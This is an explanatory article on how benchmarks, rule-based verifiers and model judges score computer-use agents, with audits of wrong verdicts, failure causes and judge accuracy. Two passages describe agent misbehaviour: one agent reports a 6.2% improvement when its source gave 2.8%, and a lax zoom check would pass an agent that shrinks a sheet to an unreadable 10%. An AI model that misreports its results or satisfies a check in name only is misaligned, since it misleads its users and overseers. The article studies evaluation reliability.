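A verdict can be wrong in two ways. A false negative would fail a finished supplier errand, perhaps because the email gives the time as "10 am", and a false positive would pass an errand whose email was never sent. To measure either error, researchers need a second judgment of runs a benchmark has already scored, usually from people who review the agent's actions and screenshots.

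### An audit of 150 recorded failures

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (July 2026), Zihan Dong and colleagues re-examined 150 public runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. The benchmarks were OSWorld, WebArena, WorkArena, VisualWebArena (related to WebArena, with tasks that depend on images) and AssistantBench, which asks questions that agents answer by searching the open web.

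Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, separately read every run and chose one of four labels: the agent failed, the agent finished and the check was wrong, the task was broken, or the record was unclear. A task counted as broken if it was impossible, its reference was outdated, or the environment had a fault. When a model labeled a run as an agent failure, it also chose a cause from a list.

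The models agreed on the label in 92.7% of runs but often differed on the cause, so they disagreed on the label, the cause or both in 74 runs. Two groups of people labelled those 74 runs, plus 30 on which the models agreed, without seeing anyone else's labels. Where the two groups agreed, their label was final, and otherwise the majority of the four opinions decided. The other 46 runs kept the models' shared label.

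| Benchmark | Runs | False negatives | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

Of the failures, 10.7% were false negatives and 4.7% came from broken tasks. WebArena and AssistantBench have the same rate for different reasons. WebArena's text matching rejected correct answers, including one that listed the five posts in a forum's top ten that recommend a single book. AssistantBench's problems came from the web itself. In one run, an agent looking for a restaurant got an error from one search engine and a CAPTCHA from the next. One of OSWorld's broken tasks asks for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that has no battery data.

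The rates for single benchmarks are rough. With only 23 runs, WebArena's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 42%. WorkArena's 0 out of 24 fits its design, because its checks read exact records and fields, but its true rate could still be as high as about 14%.

The labels are also uncertain. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

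κ = (*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

Here *a* is the share of cases on which the raters agree and *e* is the share expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The two human groups agreed on 85.6% of the 104 runs they reviewed, but κ was 0.59 because most of the runs were genuine failures, which makes chance agreement high. Between a human group and a model, κ ranged from 0.19 to 0.32. These runs are harder than average, since they include all those on which the models disagreed. Even so, the share of verdicts judged wrong varied by rater, from 7.7% for Claude to 20.2% for one human group. The audit is good evidence that wrong failure verdicts are common enough to matter, but 15.3% is not a precise estimate.

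Raters also need the screenshots. Without them, GPT-5.5 found 8 false negatives instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10.

The rate may not apply to newer agents either, because many of the web runs came from older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. As agents improve, faults in the benchmark may account for a larger share of their recorded failures. Suppose such faults cause 5% of tasks to be marked as failed for every agent. These tasks make up a tenth of the failures of an agent that scores 50%, but a third of the failures of one that scores 85%.

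The researchers examined only failures, so they can't tell how often a pass was wrong. They therefore can't tell whether the benchmarks' scores are too low or too high overall.

### Causes of the genuine failures

For each of the 122 genuine failures, the raters looked for the earliest error that caused the run to fail. In 39.3%, the agent checked its work badly or ignored feedback. Most of these agents kept repeating an action that had no effect, which accounts for 29.5% of the genuine failures. One WorkArena agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". Planning errors, such as ignoring part of the instruction or retrying a plan that couldn't work, account for another 35.2%. In only 13.9%, the error was in carrying out an action, such as clicking the wrong control. The rest were ambiguous or fitted none of these groups.

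The two largest groups, planning failures and checking failures, are hard to tell apart. Repeating an action counts as a planning failure if the agent has no alternative plan, and as a checking failure if it fails to detect that nothing has happened. The two models' agreement on causes was only moderate (κ = 0.41). But the two groups together cover about three quarters of the failures, so misplaced clicks remain a minor cause however raters divide failures between them.

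### Repairs to OSWorld

The audit's OSWorld runs came from OSWorld-Verified, so their 17.5% error rate was measured after a large repair of the benchmark. OSWorld's creators spent more than 400 hours checking the tasks before releasing the benchmark in April 2024. Over the next 15 months, companies and research groups reported about 300 problems. XLANG Lab, which maintains OSWorld, had about ten people work on them for roughly two months.

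Some tasks had stopped working because websites changed. Speedtest.net removed an export option that one task needed, and the car-rental site Budget.com began asking visitors to prove they were human. Other tasks had unreliable set-ups. In one, the user wanted to insert a picture "where my cursor is", and the test software put the cursor on the ninth line by pressing the down key eight times. If the document was still loading, the cursor ended up somewhere else.

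Many of the remaining problems involved instructions with more than one reasonable result. A "purple background" can be light or dark. A user who wants two CSV files joined may or may not want the second file's header row in the middle. In a task to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document, the empty line between them may also change, depending on how the agent selects the text. Agents also completed some tasks that the original authors had marked as impossible, for example by installing an extension to change the background of VS Code.

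The team mostly changed the checks rather than the instructions, so that old and new scores would stay roughly comparable. The new checks allow for small differences in colour, ignore currency signs that don't affect a cell's content, and accept any of several reference solutions. Where that wasn't enough, the team narrowed the instruction, for instance by requiring the agent to use only GIMP's built-in features. Each added tolerance can make a check reject fewer correct results but accept more wrong ones. For example, a wider colour range accepts more shades of purple, but it may also accept a blue.

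### Ambiguous, changing and scriptable tasks

Epoch AI reviewed 361 OSWorld tasks after this repair. One reviewer classified every task, and another gave a second opinion on a random sample. They found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks, a rate they consider normal for AI benchmarks. In one task, the agent has to calculate a price. The stored answer is 24.93, but the reviewers got 25.27. In another, the user asks for rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the check also requires noon as the time on both days. Leading agents now exceed 85% on OSWorld-Verified, so errors in a tenth of the tasks could easily determine how they rank.

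Ambiguity was more common than outright error. One user asks the agent to align the first textbox on a slide to the right, which could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it. On two of the slides, the boxes are grouped, so "first textbox" is also unclear. One reviewer thought the task had no fair answer, and the other guessed the intended answer. Interpreting vague requests is a useful skill, but an agent can operate the software perfectly and still fail such a task. Epoch AI argues that ambiguity affects at most 28% of tasks, because people completed 72% in the original study.

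The benchmark also changes over time. About 10% of the tasks depend on live web data, and XLANG Lab had changed another 10% or so of the instructions since the July 2025 repair. An agent's score can therefore rise because somebody fixed a task that used to be impossible.

An agent can complete about 15% of the tasks using only a terminal, and about another 30% by replacing much of the screen work with Python scripts. In one task, the user wants every blank cell in a range filled with the value from the cell above, which a short script can do without any clicks in the spreadsheet. The verdict is correct because the user gets the right spreadsheet, but anyone who reads the score as a measure of skill with menus and buttons will overestimate the agent.

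### Wrong passes

Epoch AI also found checks that were too lax. In one task, a spreadsheet opens at 260% zoom, and the user complains that the cells are too big and asks the agent to zoom out a little. The check requires only a lower zoom level, so an agent that shrinks the sheet to an unreadable 10% passes.

In *Who Grades the Graders?*, Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of fault on a larger scale. They work at Scale AI, which builds training tasks for computer-use agents and so has a commercial interest in better verifiers. Coding models had written 603 verifiers for the company, and all of them gave full marks to a correct reference answer. For 38 tasks, the researchers changed the most important number in each finished document, a mistake that would make the document useless to a client.

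None of the 38 verifiers failed the altered document, and 25 gave it full marks. The other 13 detected the wrong number, but it was one item in a weighted average, so the score fell by between 0.4% and 10.7%. Strict success, which requires every check to pass, would have made those 13 return 0. It would not have helped with the other 25, which had no check that could detect the change. We can probably infer little about carefully audited benchmarks from this result, because models wrote these verifiers and the initial tests used only correct answers. But it shows that accepting the right answer is weak evidence that a verifier works.

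### How a model judge works

A model judge is a language model that receives the request and a record of the run, sometimes with a list of conditions, and decides whether the agent succeeded. It can sometimes detect mistakes that no one wrote a rule for. Long runs can produce hundreds of screenshots, so the judge's designers have to choose which parts of the record to include.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares two widely used designs. The judge from WebVoyager, a benchmark on live websites, receives the screenshots (only the last 30 if there are too many) and the agent's final answer, but not the full list of actions. WebJudge first extracts the key points of the request and rates each screenshot's relevance, then decides from the most relevant screenshots and the full list of actions. It leaves out the agent's final answer,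 which may contain invented claims.

*OpenComputer* describes a model judge that checks a list of conditions in two stages. The judge first reads the agent's reasoning and actions to find the steps most likely to contain evidence for each condition. It then examines the screenshots from those steps and can retrieve others if needed. The task passes only if every condition is met.

### The verifier and the judge on 120 runs

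OpenComputer gave its finished verifiers and this judge the same checklists for the 120 runs that people had judged. The verifiers matched the human verdict on 113 runs (94%), while the judge matched it on 95 (79%). The gap was much smaller on single conditions, where the verifiers agreed with people 97.3% of the time and the judge 92.2%.

The difference grows at the task level because one misjudged condition can change the verdict on a whole task. OpenComputer's tasks have 6.9 conditions on average. If errors were independent, a judge that is right on 92.2% of conditions would get every condition right in about 57% of such tasks, and a verifier that is right on 97.3% would do so in about 83%. Both did better than that on task verdicts, partly because an error on one condition doesn't matter if the agent has also failed another. A judge can therefore be accurate on individual conditions but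 still unreliable at deciding whether the agent met all of them.

Many of the judge's mistakes come from details that are tiny in a screenshot or missing from it. Long text in a spreadsheet spills over an empty neighbouring cell, so two words typed into one cell can look as if they fill two, especially if the judge receives a scaled-down image. An agent may also format the wrong selection or edit a field in a collapsed panel, and a screenshot then shows only part of the change or none of it.

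A terminal window shows only the latest lines of output, so an earlier error message may have scrolled out of sight. The judge then has to infer from the visible lines whether the command produced its file, while a verifier can look for the file.

The comparison favours rules in one respect, because OpenComputer leaves out tasks whose conditions a program can't check reliably. It shows that rules are more accurate where developers can write and debug them, but not how the methods compare on layout, tone or websites whose data the testers can't read. The published totals also don't separate the judge's false positives from its false negatives.

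### Successes that rules miss

The best evidence for model judges comes from Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*. They collected 1,302 runs by four models on WebArena, VisualWebArena, AssistantBench, WorkArena and its harder successor, WorkArena++. Six experts on web agents labelled whether each run succeeded. The researchers compared the benchmarks' own rules and a range of model judges with those labels, measuring precision (the share of passed runs that succeeded) and recall (the share of successful runs that passed).

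| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmarks' rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o, shown the final page as text | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, shown the final screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, shown the final page as text | 64.3% | 89.8% |

The rules missed 44% of the runs that the experts considered successful, while the GPT-4o judge missed 17%. But about 30% of the judge's passes were wrong, compared with 16% of the rules' passes. No model judge reached 70% precision. Lù and colleagues care most about precision for training, because a developer who trains an agent on its passed runs will also train it on the failed runs that were passed by mistake.

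The 44% figure is not directly comparable with the 10.7% in the audit of 150 failures because the two have different denominators. Lù and colleagues divide the missed successes by all successes, while the audit's figure is a share of all recorded failures. If a quarter of the runs succeeded, for example, a recall of 55.9% and a precision of 83.8% would mean that about 13% of the recorded failures were false negatives. The studies are also not independent, because the audit's 93 web runs came from AgentRewardBench.

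The overall figures also combine benchmarks with very different results. The experts agreed with every pass the rules gave on WorkArena, but with only a quarter of those on AssistantBench. AssistantBench compares a text answer with a reference answer instead of reading a database. So the study is stronger evidence against particular rules than against checking application state in general.

The experts' labels are open to dispute too. A second annotator agreed with 89.3% of the success labels in a sample. When Rosset and colleagues had an expert re-examine 30 runs labelled as successful, the expert rejected 8. In one of these, the agent had to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose a mattress listing with a phone screenshot. If the original labels are too generous, the rules were right to fail some of the runs counted as misses. The rules' recall would be about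 76% instead of 56% if 8 in 30 of all the labelled successes were wrong and the rules had failed all of those. One expert's opinion on 30 runs can't establish that recall is this high, but it does make the 56% figure less certain.

### A judge with a rubric

Rosset and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, tried to build a judge that wrongly passes fewer runs. Their Universal Verifier is a sequence of prompts to a model. It first writes a rubric, or list of scored criteria, from the request alone. An earlier version wrote and scored the rubric in one step, and tended to invent criteria that fitted whatever the agent had done.

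The model then rates every screenshot against every criterion and selects the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. It scores the rubric twice, once from the agent's text and actions and once with the screenshots. If the scores differ, the agent may have claimed something it never saw. In one run, an agent reported a 6.2% improvement when the research abstract gave 2.8%. After a separate search for unrequested actions, the model decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. A run with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65 model calls.

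The judge also scores how well the agent worked, separately from the result. An agent that finds the right product but can't buy it because the shop requires a login can get full marks for its work and still fail the task. For a criterion that depends on an earlier one, the judge scores whether the agent acted sensibly on the information it had, so it doesn't deduct points repeatedly for one mistake. These scores are useful for diagnosis, but only the judge's decision on the result is comparable to a verifier's verdict.

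To test it, the researchers released CUAVerifierBench, a set of 246 human-labelled runs from a small agent called Fara-7B. Their own annotators labelled 140 runs, and annotators hired through Browserbase labelled the other 106. In the table, the false positive rate is the share of unsuccessful runs that the judge passed, and the false negative rate is the share of successful runs that it failed.

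| Judge and model | False positives, 140 runs | False negatives, 140 runs | False positives, 106 runs | False negatives, 106 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

The Universal Verifier passed far fewer failed runs than the older judges did in their original form. Much of that improvement on the first set came from the newer model, GPT-5.2, since the older judges also passed fewer failed runs when they used it, although they rejected more successful runs. The Universal Verifier still had the best overall agreement with people on both sets.

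But the judge marked nearly a third of the successful runs as failures, which is the weakness critics usually attribute to rules. Its low false positive rate can also be misleading, because when most runs fail, even a small rate can make a large share of the passes wrong. For the 106 runs, the published rates and an accuracy of 88% imply that only about 18 were successful. The judge would have passed about 12 of those and about 7 of the other 88, so more than a third of its passes would have been wrong.

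The Browserbase annotators labelled each run twice, before and after they saw the judge's reasoning. Their agreement with the judge rose from κ = 0.39 to 0.63. They changed 34 of their opinions on the result, 31 of them from success to failure. Some of the changes were clearly right. For example, one agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met certain conditions, and an annotator who had accepted its choice then saw a cheaper car in the same list of results. But people may also defer to a confident explanation, so their agreement after reading the judge's reasoning isn't independent evidence that the judge is accurate.

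The judge's agreement with people (κ = 0.58) is about as high as the agreement between two annotators (0.53 to 0.57). The judge is therefore a reasonable substitute for an annotator on live websites, where there is often no database to read. The study didn't compare the judge with a rule-based verifier that inspects the final state, so it can't show that the judge would outperform one.

### Judges that inspect the environment

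A judge can make up for missing screenshots if it can open the files itself. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AJ-Bench* with 516 labelled runs, including 104 from OSWorld's presentation, document and spreadsheet tasks. They replayed each office run's actions to rebuild its final state, then let the judge examine the live environment with tools. People checked all the office labels by hand because the researchers didn't trust OSWorld's scripts to catch every detail.

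They report the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Access to the environment raised GPT-5-mini's average from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. The gains were largest for GPT-5-mini on office work, where its score rose from 45.1 to 76.3 on presentations and from 64.4 to 81.9 on spreadsheets. More reasoning didn't reliably help, but giving the judge more turns to gather evidence did.

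These scores are still modest, since a judge that passes every run gets an F1 score of about 67 when half the runs are successful. A stronger model can make up for a lack of tools. Gemini 3 Pro reached 75.1 without tools, which is higher than GPT-5-mini's score with tools.

Inspection also requires an environment that the testers can restore. The researchers excluded office tasks whose final state varied between replays. When an environment can be restored, a developer could often write a rule instead. A judge with tools is most useful for conditions that the developer didn't anticipate or can't express as a rule, because it can decide what to look at during the check.

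### Mixed scoring in OSWorld 2.0

In OSWorld 2.0, Yuan and colleagues use model judges for 11.53% of the total score, and never for more than half the score of any task. The judges assess things like whether an edited image meets the visual requirements or an email suits its context. They answer yes-or-no questions instead of giving an overall grade.

This limits how much wrong verdicts change the average score. In the benchmark's own validation, the model judges disagreed with people on between 1.4% and 6.4% of the judged points. If those rates hold for complete runs, wrong verdicts change the total score by less than one percentage point.

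Strict success is less protected from judge errors, because one wrong answer can fail a perfect run. Of the four models tested, the best was right 98.5% of the time and the worst 93%. If an agent met all three judged conditions in a task, the best model would accept all three in about 96% of runs and the worst in only about 80%, assuming independent errors. The choice of judge can therefore matter more for strict success than the judge's small share of the score suggests.

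Rules in a mixed benchmark can still be too rigid. Shi, Sharma and colleagues criticise an OSWorld 2.0 task in which the agent reads emails, finds an approval letter among decoys and compiles a checklist from ten files. They say that a single comparison with a reference file decides the whole score, and that on the public leaderboard a leading model scored 0 while two weaker ones scored 1. These scores alone don't prove that the check is wrong, since a strong agent can make a mistake that a weaker one avoids.

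### Choosing a method for each condition

The choice depends on where the evidence is and whether the author can define a correct result in advance.

| Condition | Suitable method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier call starts at 10:00 on Monday | Rule | The calendar stores an exact value |
| A cell in a collapsed group contains the right formula | Rule | The cell may appear in no screenshot |
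| The email tells the supplier the new time, in any wording | Rule for recipient and delivery, model for meaning | The mail folder shows that it was sent, but many sentences would be correct |
| An arrow visibly connects two boxes | Model, shown the finished diagram | The file may not record how the arrow looks |
| The agent found a suitable hotel on a live website | Model, shown the relevant screenshots | The testers can't read the site's database |

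When a condition needs a model to judge it, the verifier should still collect the evidence. For the supplier's email, it can read the message from the sent mail and give the model the full text, so the verdict doesn't depend on which window was open. Yuan and colleagues found that their judges were generally more reliable on text than on images.

Developers also need to check that the judge receives everything it has to assess. Shi, Sharma and colleagues gave a judge a perfect financial memo, and it awarded 0.5. The software had extracted the memo's text and tables but left out the charts. The judge marked some of the chart items as correct while stating that it couldn't verify them. With the charts included, the score rose to 0.98. When evidence is missing, the judge should return "undetermined", as in OS-Omni, instead of guessing.

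A model judge can also be inconsistent. The same researchers submitted three identical copies of one result and got scores of 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175. A majority vote over several answers reduces this random variation, but it doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake every time.

A narrow question makes such mistakes easier to find. For the errand, the test author could ask the judge, "Does this message tell the supplier that the call is now on Monday 12 October at 10:00?" The email that reads "Monday at 10:00 is no good, so let's stay with Thursday" would pass a simple text check, but the correct answer to this question is no. The author can add that email to the test cases and reject any judge that accepts it.
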